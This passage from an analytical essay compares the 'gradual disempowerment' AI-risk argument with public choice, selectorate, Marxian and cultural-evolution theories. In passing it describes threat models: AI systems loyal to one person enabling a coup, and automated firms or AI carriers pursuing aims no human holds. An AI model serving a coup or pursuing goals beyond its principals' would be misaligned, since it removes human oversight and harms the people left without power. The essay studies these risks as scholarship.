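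William Niskanen argued in 1971 that officials want bigger budgets, and that the politicians who fund them often don't know what the work costs. Suppose an inspection costs 60, and Q inspections are worth 100Q − Q² in total. The net benefit is greatest at 20 inspections, which are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200. Forty inspections are worth 2,400 and cost the same, so the public gains nothing from them. An agency that can make the politicians choose between forty inspections and none will still get forty.

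### Tobacco and mutual reinforcement

Kulveit and colleagues use tobacco lobbying as an example of how economic power becomes political power. Stigler also mentioned tobacco, listing its production quotas among the ways industries use the state to keep out rivals. He wrote that industries also pay for programmes to "educate (or uneducate)" people in their own and other industries whose votes they need. It is a small step from Stigler's account to cigarette companies spending decades persuading the general public that the link between smoking and cancer was uncertain.

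The idea of a loop is equally familiar. CORE Econ's chapter teaches students that economic inequality feeds political inequality, which feeds economic inequality. It describes an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman in which an interest group asked 191 members of the US Congress to meet some of its supporters, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The requests led to a meeting with the member or the chief of staff 12.5% of the time when the group called the supporters donors, and 2.4% of the time when it called them only local residents.

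A loop of this kind can level off instead of growing without limit. Suppose a 1% rise in companies' wealth raises their political influence by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in influence raises their wealth by 0.4%. An initial 10% gain in wealth then brings a further 2%, then 0.4%, and the total levels off at 12.5%. If both effects were larger than 1%, each round would be bigger than the last. Kulveit and colleagues' forecast depends on something like this second case, and neither they nor the older writers have measured these effects for AI.

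AI might also weaken the loop. Stigler thought strong lobbies would lose some of their advantage if citizens could learn about policies and express their wishes more easily. A shopper won't spend an evening on a €1 tariff, but her AI assistant might read the bill and write to her representative for a cent. The lobbies will have assistants too, though, and representatives may learn to ignore automated letters.

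In Stigler's account, parties need both votes and resources. Automation would take away most people's resources but not their votes, so public choice alone gives no reason to expect people to lose all influence as long as elections still decide who governs.

### Shifted burdens

Kulveit and colleagues also warn of "shifted burdens", where using the state to repair the economy makes people depend more on the state. For example, a universal income funded by taxes on AI would let displaced workers live without an employer, but they would depend on the government instead.

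Management writers have used almost the same phrase, "shifting the burden", since at least 1990 for a quick remedy that weakens a more basic one. The closest match in public choice is *The Power to Tax* (1980), in which Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that when citizens decide which taxes to allow, they should assume the government will raise as much as it can from those taxes. Otherwise they may create a power for good reasons and be unable to control how the government later uses it.

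Tobacco illustrates this problem, because a legal remedy against the industry gave American states a stake in its survival. In 1998 the big cigarette companies agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion over 25 years, and many states borrowed against the money. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal against a verdict. The company warned that it might be unable to pay the states, and many of their attorneys general asked for a smaller bond.

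Rent-seeking theory also predicts the rivalry over public money that Duvenaud described to Wiblin. In Niskanen's model, the agency in charge of that money would know far more about it than the politicians supervising the agency. The warning about shifted burdens therefore follows from existing theory once AI makes people depend on public money.

### Rulers who need fewer supporters

Olson and Stigler mostly had democracies in mind. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) offered a single model for democracies and dictatorships. The *selectorate* is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the smallest group of them whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The leader can reward that coalition with private favours, such as contracts and bribes, or with public goods, such as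 clean courts, which benefit everybody.

Suppose she has a budget of one billion, and that spending it all on a public good would provide something worth 3,000 to each person:

| People whose support she needs | Private favours for each | The public good is worth to each | What she provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | The public good |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 | Private favours |

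The switch comes at a coalition of about 333,000. She needn't be kind in the first case or cruel in the second.

The size of the selectorate also matters. A supporter who helps a challenger win may not stay in the new leader's coalition for long. In the model, his chance of a place is the coalition's size divided by the selectorate's. With a selectorate of 10 million, that is 10% for the larger coalition and 0.1% for the smaller one. Members of a small coalition therefore stay loyal for less than the leader could afford to pay them, and she keeps the difference.

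AI could shrink the coalition by replacing the soldiers, police and officials whose cooperation a ruler needs. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that leaders could replace them with AI systems loyal to one person, and so seize power without winning human supporters. In the example, if the coalition falls from a million to 10,000, everybody else loses the public good, even if their opinion of the ruler and their right to vote stay the same. The forecast only changes the coalition's size in the model, unless that size reaches zero. A ruler who needed nobody wouldn't have to pay her cronies either, a case the original theorists had no reason to consider.

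A richer economy pushes the other way. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) assumes that satisfaction rises with the square root of money, so each extra unit matters less to someone who already has a lot. Suppose the public good gives as much satisfaction as a first 3,000 in favours, and AI makes the budget a hundred times larger while the public good still costs one billion. A coalition of 10,000 would then want the public good, because giving up 1% of their favours would barely hurt them. The ruler would abandon it only if her coalition fell below about 840 people. So even a narrow elite might keep everyone else fairly comfortable, which would be relative rather than absolute disempowerment.

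The 2008 article also makes an argument very close to the intelligence curse. Freedom of assembly and a free press make people more productive, which raises tax revenue, but they also help people organise a revolt. Suppressing these freedoms therefore costs a ruler who depends on taxes much more revenue than it costs a ruler with oil money or foreign aid. In the data, governments with such income tended to cut public goods when they faced the threat of revolution, while governments without it tended to provide more and become more democratic. AI revenue that needed little human work would play the same role in this argument as oil money.

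In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) reanalysed the model's main statistical tests and found that the method had failed to separate coalition size from democracy in general. Once they controlled for democracy properly, 28 of 70 results lost statistical significance and another five changed direction. The original estimate that the largest coalitions added 13.5 years to life expectancy was more than four times too large. In a reply listed on ScienceGate, Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues accepted the criticism of their method but maintained that coalition size still predicts which goods governments provide.

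*Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance* compares districts within one country and finds some support for selectorate theory. Where the president needed fewer supporters, the government favoured maize vouchers and road building, and where he needed more, it favoured health care and electricity. Comparing districts avoids some of the problems of comparing whole countries, but the test was run by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, two of the theory's inventors. The reasoning about incentives seems sound, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, and so is any forecast about AI that depends on it.

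### Whether anybody gains

In selectorate theory somebody wins, even if it is only the ruler. The same is true of an AI-enabled coup and of the scenario in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, where a small group uses AI to entrench itself. Kulveit and colleagues claim instead that influence may pass to processes that benefit no human group. If public choice theory can't account for this outcome, the idea of gradual disempowerment adds something to the theory.

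But public choice already explains how policies that benefit almost nobody can survive. In 1975 Tullock described the *transitional gains trap*. Suppose a city limits the number of taxis, and each licence earns its owner an extra 10,000 a year. At an interest rate of 5%, the price of a licence rises to 200,000. The first owners then sell. The new owners earn only an ordinary return on what they paid, and passengers pay higher fares. Hardly anyone now gains from the limit, but abolishing it would cost each owner 200,000, so the owners defend it.

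The new element is therefore a lobby with no human members, not the lack of a human beneficiary. Stigler assumed that political systems serve the desires of "members of the society", and the taxi owners are people trying to avoid a loss. An automated company might instead lobby for cheap electricity to pursue a goal that none of its shareholders chose. An economist could add such a company to Stigler's model as another bidder, with resources but no votes. The claim still extends public choice, because it needs the premise that a bidder can have aims that no person holds.

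Greenblatt and Roger's objection about loyal AI applies to the premise. If the company's AI does what its shareholders want, the shareholders are an ordinary interest group.

### Short-sighted government

Public choice also offers an explanation for why governments neglect distant problems. Citizens are the principals and politicians their agents, and citizens discipline politicians mainly by voting them out. CORE Econ's chapter points out that this encourages politicians to choose projects whose benefits appear before the next election. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Bet On It's *The Red Herring of Principal-Agent Problems*, puts more of the blame on voters. He argues that they could offer politicians bonuses for good long-run results but are too irrational to accept the idea.

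There is good evidence for this sort of short-sightedness. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on disaster preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. But they found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief and not for spending on preparation.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that AI would turn this familiar failing into a permanent loss of human control. AI systems that select information that attracts attention would push governments from one visible crisis to the next. Officials would delegate more decisions to AI to keep up, and experts in prevention would leave or move to emergency work. Eventually nobody would have the skill to challenge the AI systems, which would keep applying the values from the year they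 were built.

Sahoo models this with an equation for human decision-making capacity, C:

next year's C = this year's C × (1 − δD − α),

where D is the share of decisions delegated to AI, δ is the loss caused by delegation, and α is the loss from lack of practice, which applies only in years when people don't use their capacity. He sets δ at 8% and α at 9%. With full delegation and no practice, capacity falls by 17% a year, and only about 6% of it is left after 15 years.

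He then tries slower and faster rates, finds that capacity always passes a point of no return within 8 to 50 years, and concludes that this point is not an artefact of the numbers he chose. But it arises because his equation has no term for recovery, so people can never rebuild lost capacity, whatever the rates. If an institution restored 17% of its missing capacity each year through training, capacity would settle at half its original level instead of falling towards zero.

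The evidence is no better. Sahoo says that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from about 86% of federal spending to about 52%. The government spent roughly $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was closer to 5%. To support his rate of skill loss, he cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, a psychology article that argues against decay over time.

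Most of the argument predates its application to AI. Healy and Malhotra had already shown, with much better data, why governments favor relief over prevention. Sahoo writes of "budget-maximizing institutions", Niskanen's idea, without citing him or anyone else in public choice. The case for Sahoo's main remedy, a prevention budget that politicians can't easily raid, also resembles the standard case for independent central banks, whose governors serve long terms so that they can ignore the next election.

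His one substantial addition is the claim that short-sighted governments, lurching between crises, hand over more decisions and then lose the ability to take them back. That goes beyond the usual accounts of electoral short-termism, and researchers could test it. He suggests tracking how often officials challenge an AI system's recommendations. An agency could start counting this now, although a falling number might also mean that the recommendations were improving.

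## Marxian accounts of capital as a process beyond human control

An automated company that lobbies for a goal no shareholder chose would be new to public choice theory, but Marxists have long described an economy with an aim that belongs to nobody. Karl Marx argued in the 1860s that capital, meaning money invested to make more money, moves in a direction that no individual capitalist sets. Of all the older theories, his comes closest to the overall picture in *Gradual Disempowerment*. But Marx also thought that profit ultimately comes from human labour, which contradicts that picture.

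### Money that makes more money

Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, compares two ways of trading. A farmer sells corn for £3 and spends the money on clothes. Marx writes this as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. The exchange ends when the farmer has his clothes. A merchant buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and resells it for £110. Marx writes this as M–C–M′, where M′ is the original money plus an increment he calls *surplus value*. The merchant ends with the same kind of thing he started with, so his only reason to trade is to have more of it. Since £110 is as limited a sum as £100, he has just as much reason to invest it again, and the process has no natural end.

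Marx calls the capitalist "capital personified". A capitalist may have other interests, but he acts as a capitalist only so far as he makes the expansion of value his own aim. Marx describes value as the active party, which changes from money into goods and back, and grows as it does so. The older English translation gives value an "automatically active character", but recent scholars prefer "automatic subject", which is closer to the German. *Automatic subject* (Micaloni, 2024) applies this term to Marx's account of large-scale industry.

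In Marx's account, people make every purchase and sale, and money has no mind of its own, but competition ruins those who stop pursuing profit, so the overall direction stays the same whoever they are. The 2025 book *Why We Fear AI*, by Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, calls this a will without a willer and illustrates it with oil. An oil well as technology can extract oil, but as capital it must, because a chief executive who leaves profitable oil in the ground will soon lose her job to someone who pumps it.

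Kulveit and colleagues' claim that AI can do harm without anyone planning it, because firms and states follow local incentives, therefore has a full counterpart in Marx. The claim doesn't depend on Marxism, however. The writer and lawyer Matthew Butterick argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI could irreversibly damage democracy without malign actors or malfunctions, just by amplifying the existing concentration of capital, even while most people's material lives improved.

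### The Fragment on Machines

Marx discussed automation most directly in a few pages of the *Grundrisse* (1993 edition), a set of notebooks he wrote in 1857 and 1858. Readers now call these pages the "Fragment on Machines". He imagines industry becoming one great automaton with mechanical and intellectual organs, with workers merely its "conscious linkages". As this develops, the worker steps to the side of production and becomes its watchman and regulator.

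In the account that *Marx against Marx* summarises, part of the working day pays for the worker's keep and the rest yields a surplus. Employers replace hand tools and individual skill with automatic machinery to enlarge the second part. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* traces the idea that knowledge could be turned against workers, once machines had separated it from them, to an 1824 argument by the socialist William Thompson.

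A reader in 2026 could easily take the watchman for an office worker who approves the output of AI agents. But Marx expected a good outcome. He thought that once production needed very little labour, measuring wealth in hours of work would make no sense, production for exchange would break down, and people would have time to develop themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to replace the watchman too, and they see no reason why people with free time would have any power. By Merton's standards, the Fragment anticipates their mechanism but not their conclusion.

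### Postone and Mau on impersonal power

The historian Moishe Postone argued in *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993) that the deeper form of domination in capitalism is abstract, because people of every class have to obey pressures that their own activity creates. Many other twentieth-century Marxists focused mainly on one class dominating another.

His main example is a treadmill. Suppose weavers everywhere make 20 yards of cloth an hour, and an hour of weaving creates £1 of value. One mill buys a better loom, makes 40 yards an hour and sells them for nearly £2. When every mill has the loom, 40 yards are worth only £1, so an hour of weaving creates no more value than before, but a mill without the new loom can't survive. Kulveit and colleagues give almost exactly the same explanation, with an AI system in place of the loom, for why firms that would prefer to keep their staff won't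 be able to.

The Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács had called the working class the subject of history, but Postone gave that role to capital. According to an editor's note in an online copy of *Capital as subject and the existence of labor* (Bonefeld, 1995), both were right, because capital consists partly of the labour it employs. If so, capital can't simply use AI to get rid of workers.

Søren Mau's *Mute Compulsion* (2023), which takes its title from a phrase of Marx's, examines the same power from the worker's side. Mau argues that besides violence and ideology, there is also an economic power of capital, which works by controlling what people need to live. Someone with no land or tools has to work for someone who has them, even if nobody threatens her. Competition then constrains both employers and workers.

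Full automation would make this relationship one-sided. People would still need food, housing and energy that somebody else owned, but the owners would no longer need people's work. This is, in essence, what Kulveit and colleagues fear, and it follows from Mau's theory if we remove capital's dependence on labour. That would change the theory greatly, though, because Marxists usually define capital by its use of wage labour.

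Marxists also have a more specific account of which jobs are automated first. In *Vectors for Workers*, a lecture on theories of automation, Pasquinelli (2025) quotes Marx's remark that machinery is the most powerful weapon for suppressing strikes, and argues that employers have automated where labour was expensive and resistance strong. On his account, employers often automate partly to weaken workers' power to strike, whereas Kulveit and colleagues treat the loss of that power as a side effect of cutting costs. Researchers could test Pasquinelli's account by checking whether, among workplaces with similar wages and tasks, those with strong unions adopt AI sooner.

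*Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) reports the counterargument that automation is "bounded" where workers are cheap and badly organised, because firms can profit from them without buying expensive machines. This would slow gradual disempowerment, since each fall in wages would give firms less reason to automate further. But the effect would end if AI cost less than people need to live on, because workers could not survive on a wage low enough to compete.

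### Whether capital could run without people

*Inhuman Power* (2019), by Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, is the Marxist book that comes closest to the AI safety literature. According to Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, they criticise some on the left for minimising AI by pointing to the hidden human workers who still clean its data, and others for celebrating it as a machine that socialists could take over and use for general leisure. They think that AI is instead becoming part of the infrastructure of capitalism, as railways and electricity did, and that its developers aim to give capital "unprecedented independence from labour".

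In their third chapter, Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors ask what would happen if AI could do everything people do. They question Marx's view that only humans can really labour, citing studies of animals and the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. With such AI, humanity might become "outdated hardware" for capital. They were describing gradual disempowerment in the economy more than five years before Kulveit and colleagues' paper, but they say much less about how culture and the state would change. They think only a communist revolution could prevent this outcome, and they consider a universal income combined with ecological planning inadequate.

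*Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) points out that Marx expected automation to abolish wage labour but did not foresee non-human agents controlling capital. His theory has an obvious place for them, though. If the capitalist matters only for carrying out capital's movement, a machine that reinvests more reliably could do it better. Marxists therefore need only one new premise, that something other than a person can fill the owner's role, to conclude that owners lose control too.

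The British philosopher Nick Land accepts much of this description and welcomes what it describes. His position differs from Marxism because he does not want to free anyone from capital. In a short talk, *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence* (Land, 2014), he said that a single question had guided his work for twenty years: whether capitalism and AI are heading for the same end. He noticed that people who wanted to make AI safe were repeating an older argument about whether anyone should control markets.

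Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, contrasts the feedback in capitalism with that of a thermostat, which corrects any change to keep a room at one temperature. He argues that commerce and industry stimulate each other, so the process keeps accelerating and has no purpose except its own growth. Mankind is its "temporary host, not its master". He sees nothing to criticise in this, and thinks the only way forward is deeper into the process. d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, describes how technology billionaires took up these ideas long after Land wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

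Land offers little reason to believe that the process can't stall. Two things can reinforce each other and still level off, as wealth and lobbying did in the earlier example. He also relies heavily on the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, and *The Ecstasy of Acceleration* calls his interpretation of them problematic. His forecast resembles the worst case described by Kulveit and colleagues, who hope to prevent the outcome he treats as certain.

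### Where profit comes from

Marx's theory and the AI argument differ on what full automation would do to growth. In Marx's theory, only living labour creates new value. A machine passes on the value of the work that went into building it but adds no new value. Each firm gains by replacing workers before its rivals do, but once all firms have done so, they have shrunk the source of everyone's profit.

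Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, turns this into a model. Let L be the total amount of work, α the share that AI does, φ the value that a unit of human work creates and w the wage for it. Surplus value is then

(φ − w)(1 − α)L.

The rate of profit is surplus value divided by all the capital that firms advance, which is their wage bill plus what they spend on machines and AI. Suppose L is 100, φ is 2 and w is 1. Firms start with machines worth 100, and each unit of work they automate requires AI costing 0.5:

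| Share of work automated | Wages | Machines and AI | Surplus value | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 50% | 50 | 125 | 50 | 29% |
| 90% | 10 | 145 | 10 | 6% |
| 100% | 0 | 150 | 0 | 0% |

In Song's account, profit disappears unless new kinds of human work appear quickly enough. The creation of such work is Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect in Marxist terms. In Korinek and Suh's model, by contrast, a fully automated economy keeps growing quickly.

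Part of this conflict is only about words. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) stresses that Marx distinguished value from wealth and counted both nature and labour as sources of wealth. An automated economy could therefore make ten times as many shirts while their total value, in Marx's sense, fell to zero. The substantive question is whether anyone would keep investing in such an economy.

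It seems clear that profits could exist without workers. Suppose 100 robots can gather materials and build 110 robots in a year, after which the first 100 wear out. The owner now has 10% more robots and can start again. This is M–C–M′ without workers. The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev made essentially this point in 1898, arguing that profit could exist in an economy where machines produced everything. A strict Marxist can reply that the robots have no value, but then firms' capital has no value either, and the rate of profit is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Song gets a rate of zero because the machines in the model keep some value even when replacing them takes no human labour.

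A crisis could still come from a lack of customers, since workers without wages can't buy shirts. Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, another Russian economist, answered that objection in 1905. He imagined that machines had replaced every worker but one and argued that the economy could go on making machines and luxuries for its owners. He persuaded few Marxists of the time. David Ricardo, whom Marx studied closely, is also nearer to the AI argument than Marx is. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* notes that Ricardo took the threat of technological unemployment more seriously than Marx did and saw no link between automation and falling profits.

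Marxists disagree about why machines can't create value. Wright (2021), in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, argues that people, unlike machines, can act to change the level of profits. The reply in Cosmonaut objects that Marx never explained value by human creativity. The dispute matters for AI because, if Wright is correct about the reason, an AI system that invents new products would create value as people do, and the crisis would never arrive. If value instead depends on a social relationship in which people sell their working time, a machine could not create it, however intelligent, but it is then hard to see why the absence of value should stop the robots.

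The evidence on this point favours the AI risk researchers. Their forecast of growth without workers is coherent, while Marx's prediction of crisis depends on a theory of value that most economists abandoned long ago. The disagreement also counts against the charge that their work repackages Marx, because a thesis can't restate a theory whose main prediction it contradicts. Critics would have a stronger case for repackaging if they cited Tugan-Baranovsky instead.

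The labour theory of value would be reassuring if it were true. Capital could never dispense with people without destroying its own profits, so people would always have some power over it. Postone accepted that capital undermines its own basis, but in an interview with Crisis and Critique (2016) he insisted that having limits does not mean it will collapse.

### Corporations, markets and other inhuman systems

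Several writers who don't rely on Marx's theory of value have compared AI with existing institutions. Dominic Leggett, in *Feeding the Beast* (2021), argued that a superintelligent machine that threatens humanity may already exist as corporate capitalism. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that was told to pick strawberries and ended up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang thought this single-minded pursuit of a goal was a good description of a technology company, and that Silicon Valley was imagining its own behaviour in a machine.

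Blix and Glimmer likewise suspect that speculation about superintelligent AI is often really about capital. They may well be right about where the fear of such AI comes from, but the fear could still be justified, because a company that pursues growth regardless of the harm could build an AI that does the same.

The closest match to *Gradual Disempowerment* is *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, written partly in response to Land. He describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a parent buys the car to drive a child to football. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, each time for sound commercial reasons. Eventually its shareholders are also automated institutions,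 and its batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between factories, so production continues without benefiting anyone.

Alexander reached this conclusion without a theory of value or a conspiracy. His post contains most of the economic argument in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, which acknowledges this with a brief citation, but it has much less on the state or on how losses in one system spread to another.

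Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, draw a calmer conclusion from a similar comparison. In a 2023 essay for The Economist, they wrote that markets and bureaucracies are inhuman systems that people have lived with for centuries. A price condenses what millions of people know and want into one number, and a government form reduces a life to a few categories. Markets and bureaucracies lose much detail this way, and both can treat people cruelly. In a 2025 article in Science with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, they grouped large AI models with these systems, as technologies for organising and passing on what people know, and questioned whether it helps to think of the models as intelligent agents.

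If they are right, we have long experience of restraining such systems with regulators, unions and courts. The comparison fits a model that summarises what people have written better than one that runs a company. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the older systems remained tolerable because they couldn't function without us, and the comparison leaves this out. We have survived several centuries of corporations, but those corporations needed staff and customers, so this is weak evidence about how we would fare with corporations that need neither.

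### Who gains, and whether new owners would help

Marxists usually name a class that gains from automation, and they propose changing who owns the machines. Kulveit and colleagues think that humans might lose all influence, and doubt that a change of ownership would be enough to prevent this.

As long as AI systems do what their owners want, the Marxist account of who gains is better than an account in which all humanity is disempowered. It is consistent with Greenblatt and Roger's objection that faithful AI would concentrate power in a few people, and with Trammell and Patel's forecast about wealth. It also explains what the other account can obscure: the people best placed to slow the process down have little reason to, because they may be among the last to lose by it.

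Common ownership would help only if it ended competition. In the earlier example of 100 firms, each owner gained by automating alone, but all of them were worse off once every firm had automated. If the public owned all the firms and made one decision for them, it would compare a total gain of 1,000 with a total loss of 2,000 and decide against automating. But if 100 cooperatives each owned a firm and decided separately, each would have the same incentive to automate as the capitalist owners did, and all would end up worse off. A country that owned all its firms in common would face a similar problem if it had to keep up with automated rivals abroad.

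Postone had already argued something like this within Marxism. He thought the Soviet Union had changed who owned the factories but kept the treadmill, because it still organised society around accumulation through labour. He wanted to abolish that kind of production rather than transfer it to the workers. On ownership, Kulveit and colleagues are therefore closer to Postone than traditional Marxists are, so doubts about it don't neatly divide AI researchers from Marxists.

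Public owners would also have to control the AI they owned. *Capitalism is only the first of our problems*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that a good outcome under any economic system depends first on aligning AI with people's interests. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, describes firms as betting that human labour will lose its value. He argues that neither democracies nor authoritarian states can hold autonomous AI to account, because the law judges the conduct of legal persons and an AI system isn't one. He probably overstates the problem, since a court can hold a company liable for what its software does, much as it can for a defective car. But that works only if a company or a ministry still directs the software, and a change of owner doesn't guarantee that.

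## The culture industry, the attention economy and machine-made culture

Marxists also had a theory of how capital affects songs and films. In *The Culture Industry* (1944), Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, two members of the Frankfurt School of German social theorists, wrote that "culture now impresses the same stamp on everything". If they had already explained how culture could come to shape people instead of serving them, Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture would repeat an argument made eighty years ago.

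### Formulas and their customers

Adorno and Horkheimer thought that studios and record companies worked like car manufacturers. Studios made films to a few formulas, so a viewer could tell from the opening scenes how a film would end and who would be rewarded. The differences between films were mostly superficial, like those between Chrysler and General Motors cars. A film star might wear a curl of hair over one eye to look original. Adorno and Horkheimer called this pseudo-individuality, and thought it let customers feel they were choosing when they were buying much the same thing.

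The industry usually defended itself by saying that it gave people what they wanted. Adorno and Horkheimer replied that people wanted its products because they had grown up on them, and that the studios then cited this demand to justify making more. Adorno later explained that they had dropped the phrase "mass culture" from their drafts because it suggested that the culture arose spontaneously from the masses. *culture industry* (2016) summarises an account in which people end up as unthinking, passive consumers. Kulveit and colleagues use almost the same words for one of their worst cases, in which AI manipulation turns people into "passive consumers of culture".

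Later writers explained the business behind this. In 1971 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon pointed out that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He concluded that a computer saves an organisation attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. In *The Attention Merchants* (2016), the legal scholar Tim Wu traces the sale of attention to Benjamin Day, who launched the New York Sun in 1833. Day sold his paper for a penny when others cost six cents, and profited by selling advertisers access to his readers.

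In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff argues that companies such as Google and Facebook record what people do, predict what they will do next and sell the predictions. Influencing people's behaviour can make the predictions more accurate, so in her account these companies moved from watching people to steering them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI will find and exploit human weaknesses more efficiently than earlier technology. This warning follows from Zuboff's theory without a new premise.

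But all these businesses need people. The studios needed ticket buyers, and an advertiser pays for a prediction only if somebody might buy something. This gives audiences some leverage, which they have used. In 1955, for instance, the manufacturer Zenith advertised a remote control as a way to silence commercials.

### Audiences that answer back

The standard reply to Adorno and Horkheimer is that audiences are not so passive. In 1973 the cultural theorist Stuart Hall argued that viewers may accept the meaning a programme's makers intended, accept it with reservations or reject it. David Morley then showed episodes of *Nationwide*, a BBC current affairs programme, to groups of people with different jobs and backgrounds. Bank managers mostly shared its assumptions, while trade union shop stewards rejected them. Janice Radway interviewed American women who read large numbers of romance novels,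 and found that many used reading to claim time away from their families' demands.

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar change in research on "filter bubbles", the narrow range of views that social media may show each user. Researchers first treated algorithms as decisive and later gave more weight to users' own choices.

This reply is convincing about how people interpret programmes, but less reassuring about which programmes they get, since seeing through *Nationwide* doesn't give a shop steward any say in making it. It also assumes that the audience is human.

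### Ideas that need living hosts

Kulveit and colleagues start from a different theory, *cultural evolution*, and rely on the work of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. People copy some recipes, beliefs and customs more than others, so culture has variation, transmission and selection, the three ingredients of evolution. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) distinguishes how well a cultural trait spreads from how it affects the people who have it. Some traits spread because they benefit people, as a good recipe does by feeding them well, but a chain letter spreads by frightening people into copying it.

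Harmful ideas can spread too, but the harm they do limits how far. People whom an idea kills can't pass it on, and a community that an idea badly weakens may lose out to its rivals. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and now have a handful, because they could grow only by recruiting outsiders.

A small model shows where this host limit lies. Suppose each believer makes c converts a year, a fraction l of believers leave or die each year for unrelated reasons, and the idea itself kills a fraction k. The number of believers then grows each year by the fraction

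c − l − k.

If c is 0.3 and l is 0.1, the idea can last only if it kills no more than 20% of its believers a year. At 40%, their number shrinks by a fifth every year until the idea is gone.

The limit was never very strict. An idea can do great harm without exceeding it, and competition between groups is too slow to protect against an ideology that does its damage in ten years. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of how often groups in New Guinea died out to estimate how quickly such competition could spread a custom. They concluded that it would take at least 500 to 1,000 years.

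*An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) objects that theories of this kind must treat people as passive imitators who pass on ready-made units of culture, when people actually rework ideas as they think. Hall's followers made much the same complaint about Adorno. The objection may well be right, but the host limit still holds, because people who rework an idea must also be alive to pass it on.

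### How AI carriers remove the limit

AI could take over the human part of this process in stages, and each stage weakens the limit further:

1. *AI systems make cultural material.* People still choose what to keep and pass on, so an idea that ruins them still dies out.
2. *AI systems pass ideas to people.* In the model, suppose they make 1,000 converts a year however the existing believers are doing. The idea that kills 40% of its believers no longer disappears. It settles at 1,000 / (0.1 + 0.4 − 0.3) = 5,000 believers and kills 2,000 of them every year.
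3. *AI systems choose what to spread.* Ideas that machines can easily process and reproduce then have an advantage, whether or not people like them.
4. *AI systems are also the audience.* An idea can now last with no human believers at all, and still hurt people if the systems that act on it control things people need.

Adorno, Wu and Zuboff could readily have accepted the first stage, and Zuboff describes something like the third. None of them reaches the fourth, because in their theories somebody always makes money from a human audience, and a culture industry without customers would go bankrupt.

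The theories also make different predictions. Adorno and Horkheimer expected culture to get worse for the people consuming it. In the milder of Kulveit and colleagues' scenarios, human culture flourishes more than ever but hardly matters. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which remain marginal in the countries around them even though their artists now have better tools and wider audiences.

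So this part of *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't repackage the critics of mass culture. It is much closer to work by students of evolution, whose general theory never required human carriers. *Light Will be Thrown* (2016) states that in principle any system with variation, selection and transmission could evolve. In a 2008 talk, the psychologist Susan Blackmore argued that machines were beginning to copy, vary and select information for themselves, and warned that they could carry on even if the planet became uninhabitable for humans. Brinkmann and colleagues observed in 2023 that machines might maintain cultural artefacts that humans would not. Blackmore's talk is at least an anticipation in Merton's sense. Kulveit and colleagues mainly add the explicit argument that human carriers had limited the harm, and the connection to what happens in the economy and the state.

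That connection matters because AI systems also need hosts of a kind. They run on electricity and computers that somebody pays for, so an idea that ruined all the paying customers would still die out unless machines could by then keep themselves running. The claim about culture therefore depends on the claim that the economy could do without people.

### What people pick up from machines

Brinkmann and colleagues provide a framework for studying such changes, with examples for each ingredient of evolution. The clearest example of variation comes from the board game Go. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that it calculated a human would choose once in 10,000 times. Professional players' decisions had barely improved since 1950, but they suddenly got better after the match. Players copied AlphaGo, but they also began making moves unlike both AlphaGo's and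 those of earlier players.

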